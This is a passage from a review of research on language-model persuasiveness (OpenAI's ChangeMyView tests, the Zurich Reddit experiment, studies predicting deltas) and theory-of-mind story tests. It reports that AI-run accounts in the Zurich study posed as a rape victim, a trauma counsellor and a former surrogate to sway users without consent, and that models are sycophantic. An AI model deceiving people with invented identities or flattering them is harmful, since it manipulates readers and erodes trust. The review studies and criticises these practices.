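| o1-mini | 69.5% |
| GPT-4o | 78.1% |
| o1-preview | 81.8% |

In December, OpenAI put GPT-4o, o1-preview, o1-mini and the full o1 at roughly 80% to 90%. The *o3-mini System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) gave the same range for GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini in January.

OpenAI calls this number a percentile. If $M$ is the score of a random model reply and $H$ the score of a random human reply, it is

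$$P(M > H)$$

A model can score 80% without persuading 80% of readers or writing much better replies than people do. Suppose every model reply scores 4, while half the human replies score 4 and half score 3. The model wins half the comparisons and ties the other half, so its percentile is 50% if only outright wins count, 75% if a tie counts as half a win, and 100% if ties are excluded. The average difference is half a point in each case. With a five-point scale there must have been many ties, and OpenAI doesn't explain how it handled them.

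OpenAI describes the human baseline as "existing persuasive human responses", so the random human reply came from a set that was already persuasive. OpenAI doesn't define "persuasive" in the system cards, but the obvious criterion is that the reply won a delta. Outscoring 80% of those replies would be far more impressive than outscoring 80% of all replies on the forum.

If the test measured real persuasion, then GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, was also about as persuasive as the forum's successful challengers, which is hard to believe. A more likely explanation for its score is that the graders hadn't written the posts. A reply that deals with one poster's particular worry can win a delta and still look ordinary to a stranger, who may prefer a fluent, well-organised answer. For a separate test on biology questions, OpenAI formatted the human answers to control for differences in style, but it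 mentions no such step for ChangeMyView. The models may also have seen the posts and the winning replies during training, since the posts were already public.

In *OpenAI: Our models are more persuasive than 82% of Reddit users*, Ars Technica put GPT-3.5 at the 38th percentile and o1-mini at the 77th, and described the baseline as "random humans". Both numbers differ from those in the September system card, so they probably come from a later round of testing. OpenAI (2024) did include GPT-3.5 in the chart of results for the full o1. If GPT-3.5's score really fell by 12 points between rounds, the percentile depends a good deal on which posts, human replies and graders are in the test.

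OpenAI rated the models' persuasive abilities as human-level and their risk as medium, and said the models didn't outperform top human writers. It would have counted a result well above the 95th percentile as clearly superhuman.

The reasoning models had no clear advantage over GPT-4o, which answers without a long chain of thought. In September, GPT-4o scored higher than o1-mini and only slightly lower than o1-preview. OpenAI also had people choose between short political messages from two models. They preferred o1-preview's messages to GPT-4o's 54% of the time, and o1-mini's 47% of the time. By December a newer GPT-4o was ahead of all the reasoning models in that test, but in January o1 was slightly ahead, at 53%. The same kind of training brings much larger gains in mathematics.

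### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework

OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card*, published in February 2025, omits the ChangeMyView test. The only remaining persuasion tests are two games between models. In one, a model plays a con artist and tries to talk another model into handing over money. OpenAI said it was reconsidering its approach because real-world risk depends on how people personalise content, how widely they distribute it and how often others see it, as well as on how persuasive the writing is.

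In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the policy that determines which dangerous abilities it tests for before releasing a model. The framework now covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI decided that persuasion didn't fit its criteria and said that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. Shyam Krishna of the research organisation RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that the company seemed to be changing its approach and no longer treating persuasion as a core risk.

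OpenAI's first system card under the new rules, for o3 and o4-mini, lists biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement as the tracked categories. The framework no longer requires a persuasion test before a release, but OpenAI says it still studies how persuasive its models are, so it may run the ChangeMyView test internally.

### The Zurich experiment

The Zurich researchers wanted to measure persuasion outside the laboratory, on people who didn't know they were in a study. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they used semi-automated accounts to answer 1,061 posts on ChangeMyView. They stayed anonymous and described the work in an extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). The system worked as follows:

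1. A model with web search filtered out posts that required knowledge of events after 2023.
2. The system assigned each remaining post at random to one of three conditions, balancing them by topic and by how easy the post was to read.
3. In the personalised condition only, a model read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation.
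4. Models wrote 16 draft replies.
5. A model judge compared the drafts in pairs, in a knockout tournament.
6. An account posted the winning draft, usually about 15 minutes later, after one of the researchers had checked it for harmful content.

In the generic condition, the models received only the post's title and text. A mix of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B wrote the drafts for the generic and personalised conditions. For the third condition, "community aligned", the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on comments that had won deltas so that it would write in the forum's style.

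The researchers dropped posts that later disappeared from the forum, leaving 478. They also compared each condition's success rate with those of individual users who had made at least 30 comments in the year before the experiment. "Experts" are the users in that group who already had at least 30 deltas when that year began.

| Replies | Won a delta | 95% interval | Percentile among users | Percentile among experts |
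|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 16.8% | 12% to 23% | 98.7 | 96.5 |
| Personalised | 18.0% | 13% to 25% | 99.4 | 98.2 |
| Community aligned | 9.0% | 5% to 14% | 88.9 | 75.4 |
| Human, top-level | 2.7% | 2% to 3% | | |

The forum requires top-level replies, which answer the post directly, to challenge some part of the poster's view, while comments further down may agree with it. The researchers credited a human reply with a delta if one appeared anywhere in the thread beneath it, which is fairly generous to human replies.

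In the generic condition, the system wrote 16 drafts, each possibly zero-shot, and posted the one the judge ranked first, so the result isn't the success rate of a single zero-shot answer. Even if the judge picks the better of two drafts only 70% of the time, the best of the 16 will win all four of its tournament matches about 24% of the time, compared with 6% if the system chose at random. Models aren't always good judges of persuasion, so the real benefit may have been smaller. The researchers didn't test posting a random draft, which would have shown how much the tournament added.

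Amirizaniani and colleagues scored models by how closely their replies resembled popular human ones. In the Zurich experiment, the fine-tuned model's replies were designed to resemble successful human ones, but they won about half as many deltas as the generic replies. Fine-tuning may not explain the whole gap, since the fine-tuned drafts came from one model and the generic drafts from three. With about 159 posts in each condition, the gap also only just exceeds the margin of error. Still, the result gives no reason to think that more human-like replies are more persuasive.

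### Consent, objections and the unpublished paper

Nobody on the forum had agreed to take part. The researchers told the moderators only after they had finished collecting data, though ChangeMyView's rules forbid undisclosed AI comments. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* reports that the researchers argued disclosure would have made the study unfeasible and the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules. They apologised for breaking them.

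The accounts also used invented identities. According to the moderators, one posed as a rape victim, another as a trauma counsellor, and a third as a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that a prompt to the models falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. Sara Gilbert, who directs a research lab on online communities at Cornell, worried about the damage to the forum, since people may be less willing to debate if they suspect the other side is a bot. The moderators said they were happy to help researchers who approached them first. They pointed to OpenAI's test as an alternative, because it used a downloaded copy of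 the forum and didn't experiment on its users.

The University of Zurich's ethics committee had approved the study. After the moderators complained, the university formally warned the lead researcher but refused to block publication because it considered the risks minimal and the findings important. The researchers then decided not to publish, so their short write-up is the main record of the experiment. It lacks the detail needed to check several of the results.

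### How far to trust the delta rates

The researchers discarded 583 posts, more than half of those they had answered. A poster who deletes a post, or loses it for breaking the forum's rules, is probably less likely to have given a delta, so leaving these posts out may have inflated the success rates, and the human rate too if the researchers calculated it the same way. The reply might also influence whether the poster deletes the post. If so, random assignment no longer guarantees a fair comparison among the remaining posts.

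If the three conditions were about equal in size, the models' replies won roughly 70 deltas on the 478 posts, a rate of about 15%. In the worst case, where none of the discarded posts produced a delta, the overall rate would fall to 6.6%, still more than twice the human rate. The Decoder's totals give a similar rate of 7.7% (137 deltas for 1,783 comments), though it isn't directly comparable because the accounts made more comments than there were posts in the study. The deletions could therefore explain a good part of the models' lead but probably not all of it.

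The human baseline is a bigger problem because it is observational. The researchers randomly assigned posts to the models' conditions, but they didn't control which people replied to which posts or how hard those people tried. The 2.7% average includes hasty comments by people who didn't particularly care about winning a delta. It also includes late replies, which Tan and colleagues found do much worse than early ones, whereas the models usually replied within about half an hour. The researchers report that their results held up when they controlled for the delay.

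Comparing the models with experts deals with some of these objections, since people who have won 30 deltas must take the forum fairly seriously. The generic replies did better than about 96% of them. But experts also write comments in a hurry, and few would write 16 drafts first. *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, covered in the newsletter Import AI (2025), compared models with people who were paid to persuade and found the models more persuasive. That makes it less likely that the models' lead in Zurich was only due to lazy human commenters.

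Even a perfectly fair comparison of deltas would measure only persuasion, which can rest on an invented identity. The Decoder describes an account that argued against a ban on paid surrogacy by claiming to have been a surrogate mother. A reader might reasonably treat that as testimony and change their mind, although the experience never happened. An honest challenger without the experience couldn't use that argument. The researchers didn't report how replies with invented experiences compared with the rest, so nobody knows how many deltas depended on them.

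A delta can also reflect a fairly small change. The Zurich write-up reproduces a discussion in which someone proposed higher pay for teachers of subjects with staff shortages. A comment objected that this would cause resentment between departments, and the poster gave it a delta, with thanks for pointing out factors they had ignored. Nothing in the exchange shows that the poster gave up the proposal, and the experiment didn't measure whether posters' new views lasted.

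### Whether it helped to know the poster

The personalised replies won deltas only 1.2 percentage points more often than the generic ones, which suggests that a reply can persuade without being tailored to the reader's background.

This reading calls for caution for two reasons. The first is that the experiment was too small to measure the benefit of personalisation precisely. With about 159 posts in each condition, the margin of error on the difference is about 8 percentage points either way, so personalisation might have raised the success rate by half or lowered it.

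The other is that gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics are a poor substitute for what someone thinks. In the earlier example about visiting parents, knowing that the poster's father hasn't phoned in six years would help much more than knowing the poster's age and home town. That fact is in the post, so the models in the generic condition would have had it too. They may have reasoned about the poster's beliefs and feelings from the text, or listed good objections to the opinion. Models could have done either in both conditions, so the small difference between the conditions can't show which they did.

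Controlled trials elsewhere support personalisation more strongly. The Zurich researchers cite three earlier experiments in which personalisation significantly improved models' persuasiveness, including a randomised trial by Salvi and colleagues (2024), *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*. Those findings are compatible with a small gain on ChangeMyView, given the wide margin of error. Personalisation may also help less on the forum, because posters have to explain their reasons. A personal profile adds more when a model has only someone's position, such as opposition to a smoking ban, than when it also has their argument.

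The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in a survey experiment that models were most persuasive in long conversations full of information. It expects persuasive ability to grow with larger models, but perhaps more with better post-training, the training a model gets after it has learned to predict text. The importance of information fits the idea that models persuade largely by supplying facts and arguments, which they can do without knowing much about the reader. But a long conversation also lets a model find out what someone believes and respond to it, so understanding the person may also matter. AISI cautions that people may not choose to have such conversations outside an experiment.

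Together, these studies make it hard to treat persuasiveness as a test of theory of mind. Demographic details seem to help in some settings, but a model can use a detail such as someone's age by relying on a stereotype about people that age.

### How the 2024 verdict can still hold

Amirizaniani and colleagues found GPT-4's reasoning adequate in only 36% of replies. Within a year, other researchers reported that models outperformed nearly everyone on ChangeMyView. The studies used the same forum but differed in almost every other way.

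| | Amirizaniani and colleagues | OpenAI | Zurich researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest models | GPT-4 | GPT-4o, o1, o3-mini | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B |
| Replies tested | Five short replies from one prompt | Replies written to persuade the poster | The judge's favourite of 16 drafts |
| Who scored them | Computer science students | Human graders | The posters |
| What they scored | Adequate reasoning, yes or no | Persuasiveness, from 1 to 5 | Whether their view had changed |
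| Same scoring for human replies? | No | Yes | Yes, but without random assignment |

The percentages don't conflict even if one ignores these differences. If 36% of the replies in a set had adequate reasoning and 17% won deltas, every delta could have gone to a reply with adequate reasoning. The models look good in the Zurich study because the human rate was so low, and the 2024 study has no human rate for comparison.

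Freeborn and colleagues' results suggest that the replies that win deltas may not be the ones with the best reasoning. A student applying the 2024 checklist might reject a reply because its conclusion doesn't follow, while the poster might give it a delta for raising a point they hadn't considered.

The better models and the selection from 16 drafts probably explain part of the difference too. An easy way to find out how much would be to have the same assessors rate the old GPT-4 replies, the Zurich replies and the human ones for both reasoning and persuasiveness.

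The persuasion results undermine the broader claim that models fall short of people at answering these posts. OpenAI's graders preferred the models' replies to persuasive human ones, and posters gave deltas to the models far more often than to other users. The results don't undermine the narrower claim that models are bad at reasoning about another person's mind, because neither experiment tested it. The comment about teachers' pay, for example, won its delta with an objection that would apply to anyone who held the same opinion.

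## Predicting whether a reply changed its reader's mind

In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li showed eight models old replies from the ChangeMyView forum and asked whether each one would change the original poster's view. The best model, GPT-5.5, was right about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers conclude that models respond to arguments differently from people. But they compared the models only with the posters themselves, and in earlier research, people who tried to predict which replies had changed someone else's mind did about as badly.

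### Eight models and 3,016 pairs

The replies came from discussions from 2013 to 2015 that Tan and colleagues had collected. Chen, Chen and Li picked replies that had won a delta without any further exchange, and paired each with a random reply to the same post that hadn't won one. The models judged the replies in these 3,016 pairs one at a time. In the main version of the test, the prompt told the model that it was the post's author and asked whether the reply had changed its view.

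Cohen's kappa between the models' answers and the posters' deltas ran from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5. Because half of the replies had won a delta, these figures convert easily into accuracy. If a model says yes to a share $q$ of the replies, the agreement expected by chance is

$$p_e = 0.5q + 0.5(1 - q) = 0.5$$

for any value of $q$. Observed agreement is then $0.5 + \kappa/2$, which is 54% for GPT-4o-mini and 59% for GPT-5.5.

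Neither model distinguished successful replies from unsuccessful ones well, and they made different kinds of mistakes. GLM-4.7 usually predicted failure, predicting success for 38% of the successful replies and 27% of the unsuccessful ones. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite usually predicted success, with rates of 84% and 75%.

The models agreed with one another more than with the posters, with kappas between 0.190 and 0.548. Chen, Chen and Li take this as a sign that models share a way of judging arguments that differs from people's. That may be right, but weather forecasters who use the same data also tend to agree with one another more often than they are right. Two forecasters who predict rain every day agree perfectly, even if it rains on only 60% of days.

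### What swayed the posters and the models

The researchers also looked for features of a reply that were associated with changing the reader's mind. In the table, an odds ratio above 1 means replies with more of the feature were more likely to succeed, and a ratio below 1 means they were less likely to. An asterisk marks ratios that don't differ significantly from 1.

| Feature of the reply | Posters | Models |
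|---|---|---|
| Length | 1.46 | 1.36 |
| Links to other sites | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| Vocabulary that differs from the post's | 1.15 | 0.91 |
| Definitive words such as "certainly" | 1.07 | 1.01* |
| Bullet points or numbered lists | 1.06* | 1.05 |
| "We" and "our" | 1.03* | 0.90 |

The clearest difference is that posters favoured replies with new content, while models favoured replies that stayed close to the post. The measure only counts words, so an old point in new wording also counts as new content. Tan and colleagues had already found in the same data that different wording was the best single sign of a successful reply, so the result for posters isn't independent confirmation of that finding.

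Some of the other contrasts are doubtful. According to the paper's abstract, models favour surface formatting, but their ratio for bullet points and lists is almost identical to the posters'. The models' ratio is statistically significant and the posters' falls just short of significance, probably because pooling the judgments of eight models gave the researchers far more data for the models.

The researchers also report that models, unlike posters, were more open to persuasion when the post often used words such as "I" and "my". The study's design largely guarantees this contrast, because every post appears with equal numbers of successful and unsuccessful replies. No feature of the post alone can therefore predict which replies succeeded.

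Another model, GPT-5.1, labelled each reply by whether it appealed to logic, emotion or credibility, such as personal experience or expert sources. Of the roughly 60 replies that relied on emotion alone, 42% had won deltas, but the models accepted only 24% on average. Because there were so few of these replies, the 42% figure has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

The models gave more weight to credibility when a reply combined it with other appeals. They accepted 66% of the replies that used all three appeals, while the posters accepted 57%. This group had about 900 replies, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but these replies may also be longer or better in other ways. When credibility was the only appeal, the models and the posters both accepted about 30% of replies, though this group had only about a dozen.

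### Playing the poster or watching from outside

In a second version of the test, the prompt described the model as an outside observer and asked it to predict whether the reply had changed the poster's view. All eight models predicted a change less often than in the first version, and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite showed the largest drop.

| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | As the poster | As an observer |
|---|---|---|
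| Rejected a reply that won a delta | 8.0% | 38.2% |
| Accepted a reply that didn't | 37.6% | 8.6% |
| Total errors | 45.6% | 46.8% |

Changing the role in the prompt reduced the share of replies the model accepted from about 80% to about 20%, but its accuracy hardly changed. Its verdict depended more on the role than on whether the reply had changed its reader's mind.

Chen, Chen and Li suspect that the cause is sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with whoever is addressing them. A model that plays the poster receives the reply as a message to itself, so it would be more likely to concede than an observer. People usually err in the opposite direction, expecting persuasive messages to affect others more than themselves.

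The observers' caution may also have been reasonable. Few human replies win deltas, so someone who knows ChangeMyView should expect almost any reply to fail. The prompt omitted the fact that half of the replies in this sample had succeeded. A model could rank replies fairly well and still get a low kappa because it predicted success too rarely or too often.

Asking for probabilities avoids part of this problem. Freeborn and colleagues did this with Llama 3.1 and graded the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. Lower is better, and a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25. The larger version of the model scored 0.312. Rescaling its forecasts using a small amount of data improved the score to 0.238, still slightly worse than the reference forecast's, which works out at about 0.231. Badly scaled probabilities therefore caused most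 of the shortfall, but correcting them didn't make the model a useful forecaster.

### How well other people predict deltas

A poster who awards a delta is reporting that their own view changed. The models had only the post and the reply, so the fair comparison is with a person who has read only the same text. Chen, Chen and Li didn't make that comparison, but Hidey and McKeown (2018) had run a similar test on people in *Persuasive Influence Detection*. They showed crowd workers 200 ChangeMyView discussions, each with one successful and one unsuccessful argument. The workers judged whether each argument would convince the poster, then chose the better one. They had to take at least five minutes on each discussion and justify their answers.

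The majority vote of three workers was right 57% of the time when they judged single arguments and 55% of the time when they chose between two. With only 200 discussions, the second figure is too close to 50% to rule out guessing. Hidey and McKeown also trained a neural network on thousands of earlier discussions, and it beat the workers on both tasks.

Models do no better than the workers when they score the replies separately. In *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies*, Labruna, Modzelewski and colleagues (2026) had five models rate each reply from 1 to 10 without seeing the post, then checked how often the successful reply in each pair had the higher rating. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was right 55.5% of the time, slightly less often than Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model. Asking the models to choose directly between two replies didn't work,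 because they tended to pick whichever came second. Guiding them through six persuasion strategies improved their predictions.

| Who predicted | Single replies | Choosing between two |
|---|---|---|
| Eight models, Chen, Chen and Li | 54% to 59% | |
| Five models, Labruna and colleagues | | 54% to 57% |
| Crowd workers, Hidey and McKeown | 57% | 55% |
| Trained network, Hidey and McKeown | 63% | 72% |
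| Trained classifier, Tan and colleagues | | 65% |

Hidey and McKeown paired arguments on similar topics, which makes the choice harder than with Chen, Chen and Li's random pairs. But Hidey and McKeown's workers also saw any later comments by the same challenger, which may have made it easier. Given these differences, there is no good evidence that GPT-5.5 predicts deltas worse than an untrained person does. It does predict them worse than programs trained on the outcomes of thousands of past discussions.

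Those programs don't necessarily understand posters any better. Length alone was enough to identify the winning reply in about 60% of Tan and colleagues' pairs, and in 66% when it included later comments. Hidey and McKeown's workers would probably have been more accurate if they had counted words. A program trained on past deltas can learn this kind of pattern without representing anyone's beliefs.

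A study with a finer rating scale also found that outsiders have trouble spotting the successful comments. Guo, Zhang and Singh (2020, *In Opinion Holders' Shoes*) had 29 US military reservists rate the persuasiveness of comments in 72 ChangeMyView discussions from 1 to 5. Comments with a delta averaged 3.42 and the others 3.18. Given how widely the ratings varied, if one comment with a delta and one without were picked at random, the one with the delta would get the higher rating roughly 57% of the time. The reservists also disagreed a good deal with one another.

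A group's verdict seems easier to predict than an individual's. *Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?* (Rescala, Horta Ribeiro et al., 2024) used debates from debate.org, where readers voted on which side had argued more convincingly. GPT-4 matched the majority's verdict 60.5% of the time and individual voters matched it 60.7% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing among the three possible answers, which included a tie. The researchers also asked GPT-4 and crowd workers to predict which side a particular voter would agree with after the debate, given details such as the voter's education, income and party. GPT-4 was right 44% of the time and crowd workers 40%. GPT-4's lower score on this task is consistent with individuals being harder to predict than majorities, though the two tasks also differ in other ways.

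### Why accuracy can't be very high

A missing delta doesn't prove that a reply failed. The poster may not have read it, or may have given the delta to an earlier reply that made the same point. Tan and colleagues partly dealt with unread replies by using only discussions in which the poster was still commenting after at least three unsuccessful challenges. Chen, Chen and Li acknowledge that a reply also counts as unsuccessful if it persuaded the poster only after further exchanges.

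Missing deltas can't explain most of the models' errors, though. If 20% of the replies without a delta did change the poster's mind, a judge who knew which replies had worked would accept those and every reply with a delta. That judge would still be right 90% of the time by the study's count, far more often than GPT-5.5.

The unpredictability of individual posters is probably a bigger limit. Suppose one reply has a 20% chance of winning a delta from a particular poster and another has a 10% chance. In cases where exactly one of them wins, the probability that it is the better one is

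$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.8} \approx 0.69$$

So a judge who always recognised the better reply would be right in only 69% of such pairs. If the chances were 15% and 10%, the figure would be 61%. Nobody knows the limit for Chen, Chen and Li's sample, but a result of 59% could be much closer to that limit than to 100%.

### Writing persuasively and predicting persuasion

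In the Zurich experiment, the models' generic replies won deltas about six times as often as human ones. Models can do this and still predict deltas only slightly better than chance, because writing persuasively doesn't require knowing which replies will succeed. The generic replies succeeded 17% of the time, so predicting failure every time would be right 83% of the time, with a kappa of 0.

A writer can also make several arguments in one reply. Suppose a model answers the post about "be yourself" with three objections, each with a 7% chance of persuading the poster. If those chances are independent, the whole reply has about a 20% chance (1 − 0.93³). The model can get this benefit without identifying which objection matters to the poster, but identifying it would help a great deal in predicting whether someone else's reply will work.

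People who work on persuasion also have trouble predicting it. Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024) describes a study in which professionals from campaigns, polling firms and advocacy groups judged the effect of 172 political messages. They were no more accurate than members of the public, and neither group did much better than chance, according to Cosmos' *No-one is good at judging spin*. The study didn't test whether the professionals write more persuasive messages, so the comparison with models is partial.

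Poor prediction limits what a model can gain from choosing among its own drafts, as the Zurich system did. If a judge picks the better of two drafts 57% of the time, the best of the 16 drafts would win the tournament only about 11% of the time, less than twice as often as it would by random choice. The benefit could be larger, because a judge may recognise the better draft more often than it can predict a particular poster's delta. A developer could instead use a classifier trained on past deltas, but a model rewarded by that classifier might mostly learn to write longer replies.

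## Story tests of beliefs and intentions

A model can win deltas without understanding the people who award them. Researchers usually test theory of mind more directly, by giving the model a short story and asking what a character believes, wants or means. The leading models of 2025 answered questions about the best-known stories almost perfectly but did worse on some altered or unfamiliar ones. Researchers disagree about what a correct answer shows.

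### The early dispute

Michal Kosinski's study, first posted in 2023 and published in 2024, tested 11 models on two kinds of false-belief story. One follows the Sally-Anne pattern, and the other involves a misleading label. For example, Sam finds a bag of popcorn marked "chocolate", can't see inside, and reads the label. The model has to predict what she thinks the bag contains. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote 40 new tasks so that models couldn't rely on memory. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) report in their review of the dispute, *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, that GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-old children do.

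Kosinski argued that either models have theory of mind or the tests that psychologists have long used on children don't measure it.

Tomer Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard, responded in 2023 by making small changes to the stories. In one, the bag is transparent, so Sam can see the popcorn. GPT-3.5, which had passed the original version, still predicted that she would believe the label. A model could produce both answers by learning that characters in such stories believe what labels say, without working out what Sam can see.

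Ullman argued from a set of examples. Shapira and colleagues then ran a wider range of tests, published in 2024 as *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* In one of their stories, a hard drive full of audio files is labeled "video files", and before an engineer reads the label, her boss tells her to ignore it. Models failed on such altered stories, and Shapira and colleagues concluded that shallow shortcuts could explain the models' earlier successes.

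Both arguments assume that people find the altered stories easy. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, checked this with 757 people, who failed on half of the alterations. Hu and colleagues note that the GPT models did significantly worse than the people. So the alterations did expose a weakness in the models, but a smaller one than it seemed when people were assumed to answer perfectly. It's also unclear whether the failures show a poor understanding of beliefs, because someone who understands beliefs well could still forget that people can see into a transparent bag.

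### Comparisons with people

In their main experiment, Strachan and colleagues gave five tests to 250 people and three models, running each model in 15 separate chats. The tests covered false beliefs, irony, hints, faux pas, and "strange stories" about things like lies and misunderstandings. The researchers wrote new items for every published test. People and models all scored nearly perfectly on false beliefs. GPT-4 scored significantly higher than people on irony, hints and strange stories, and significantly lower on faux pas.

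In one faux pas story, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa visits, calls them horrible and says she hopes Jill will replace them. The key question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the expected answer is no. GPT-4 recognised that Jill would feel hurt but usually answered that the story didn't make clear whether Lisa knew. The GPT models answered that the speaker knew in only two of 349 responses to such questions. When the researchers asked instead whether the speaker was more likely to have known or not known, GPT-4 got every item right.

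LLaMA2-70B, otherwise the weakest of the three models, beat people on the original faux pas test. Follow-up tests suggested that it simply tended to say that characters didn't know things, which happened to match the answer key. GPT-4 lost marks for caution that a strict reader might share, so the scores ranked the models in the wrong order.

Street and colleagues (2024) tested longer chains of beliefs about beliefs. GPT-4 and Google's Flan-PaLM performed at or near adult level, and GPT-4 did better than adults on sixth-order questions, which nest six mental states inside one another. People may find these questions hard mainly because they lose track of the chain. A model has every word of the story available as it answers, so GPT-4's advantage could come from better access to the text.

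Smaller models do less well. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, tested 41 openly available models on 192 passages in which somebody moves an object, half of them with the object's owner watching. They measured which location each model gave the higher probability as the ending of a sentence such as "John thinks the book is in the", rather than asking it a question. Only 14 of the 41 models responded reliably to whether the owner had seen the move. The best model scored 74.5%, the average was 56.4%, and people scored 82.7%. A tenfold increase in size added about eight percentage points to a model's accuracy.

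### Choosing an answer and writing one

In many of these tests, the model picks an answer from a list, which is easier to mark but may give the answer away. Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2023), in *FANToM*, built a test that asks about the same conversation in several formats. They had a language model write 256 conversations that people join and leave. In one, Kailey steps out for coffee, and while she is away Linda tells David and Sally that her dog is a golden retriever. The test then asks six types of question:

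1. What breed would Kailey think Linda's dog is? The model answers in its own words.
2. The same question, with a choice between "Kailey believes Linda has a golden retriever" and "Kailey does not know the breed".
3. Who knows the correct answer to "What breed is Linda's dog?" The model lists every such person.
4. Does David know the correct answer? The model answers yes or no, and does the same for each person.
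5. Who knows that Linda has a golden retriever? The model again makes a list.
6. Does Sally know that? The model answers yes or no for each person.

The answers to all six questions depend on who was present when Linda described the dog. A model gets credit for the whole set only if every answer is right. Kim and colleagues call it "illusory" theory of mind when a model answers correctly in one format but fails in another that needs the same reasoning.

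By that standard, most of the models' success in 2023 was illusory. With "let's think step by step" in the prompt, GPT-4 completed 26.6% of the sets in June 2023, even with the written-answer questions left out. The same version of GPT-4 completed 14.8% in October. Graduate students completed 28 of 32 sets (87.5%). Models were better at choosing Kailey's belief from two options than at listing who knew about the dog, although the first answer should follow from the second. They also did significantly worse when they wrote the belief in their own words than when they chose it. Even when choosing, many scored around 50% or less, no better than guessing.

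Scoring whole sets is harsh because a typical set requires about 12 answers, including separate yes-or-no answers for each person. A model that got each answer right 90% of the time, independently of the others, would complete only 28% of the sets (0.9¹²). The students answered only the multiple-choice and list questions, so they had fewer chances to make a mistake. But a model that correctly tracked who heard about the dog shouldn't make independent mistakes; it should get nearly all the answers in a set right or make the same mistake throughout. GPT-4's answers about whether a character knew the answer and whether that character knew the fact were consistent only 73% of the time at best.

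A program marked each written answer by checking whether it was closer in meaning to the correct belief or to the incorrect one. The program might reject a correct answer such as "Kailey doesn't know that Linda has a golden retriever" because it shares so many words with the wrong answer.

Later studies found that the effect of listing answer options depends on the model and the test. Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, removed the options from HiToM, a set of stories about moved objects that tests up to fourth-order beliefs. DeepSeek R1 improved from 55% to 69%, while Qwen3-8B without reasoning fell from 56% to 51%. With the options, the reasoning model had searched for support for each of as many as 15 answers; without them, it worked through the story in order. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Smarter Than Chimpanzees?*, found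 little difference between choosing a prediction of what a character would do from two options and writing one. However, they used a model to mark each written prediction by matching it to one of the two original options, and dropped the roughly 7% that matched neither.

In all these cases, the model writes its own answer, but the question still has a single correct one. Gong and colleagues had difficulty with questions that have more than one reasonable answer. One, from another test called ToMBench, asks why a girl smiles at her friend while they watch other children play. A model that reasoned before seeing the options guessed that the smile was a signal to go to the park, which was reasonable but not among the options. ChangeMyView is closer to this case, because a sensible idea about what the poster cares about may not be one that an assessor had in mind.

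### Reasoning models on the classic tests

Grading the explanation as well as the answer makes a test harder to pass by luck. Max van Duijn and colleagues did this in *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2023), which compared 11 models with children aged seven to ten. Their rubric, which de Haan and colleagues later reused, gives full marks only when both the answer and the reasoning are correct. Most of the models scored below the children, though some instruction-tuned models scored above the children.

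De Haan, van Duijn and colleagues repeated these tests in 2026 with reasoning models. DeepSeek R1, GPT-5 and Claude got full marks on three first-order and three second-order Sally-Anne-style stories. They were also nearly perfect on strange stories and on long tales of intrigue with up to five levels of belief. GPT-5 made only one partial mistake across all these tests. Claude did almost as well with its reasoning switched off, so most of the classic tests are now too easy to show whether reasoning helps.

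Some of the remaining mistakes are debatable. In one strange story, a boy is cleaning the kitchen when he opens a cabinet, and a pack of flour falls out and bursts. His father walks in and says that everything is so clean now. Claude considered sarcasm but decided that the father had looked only at the clean part of the room and missed the flour. The researchers gave this answer partial credit but admitted that the explanation made some sense.

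### A flower on a suitcase

De Haan and colleagues also wrote a new story for each of Ullman's alterations, because his originals may have been in the models' training data. The table shows average scores, out of 1, for the seven alterations with published results. Each row covers one story and two questions.

| Alteration | GPT-5 | Claude | DeepSeek R1 | Claude without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
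| The mislabelled box is see-through | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| The character can't read the sign | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| A trusted friend says what is in the box | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| The character filled and labelled the box | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Somebody moves an object between see-through containers | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Somebody moves an object that stays in plain view | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
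| The mover phones to announce the move | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

In the story that every model failed, Adu puts a flower on a chest and goes to school. While he is away, Lin moves the flower from the chest onto a suitcase and leaves. Adu comes back into the room, not knowing what happened in his absence. The model has to complete the sentences "Adu will look for the flower on the" and "Adu thinks the flower is on the".

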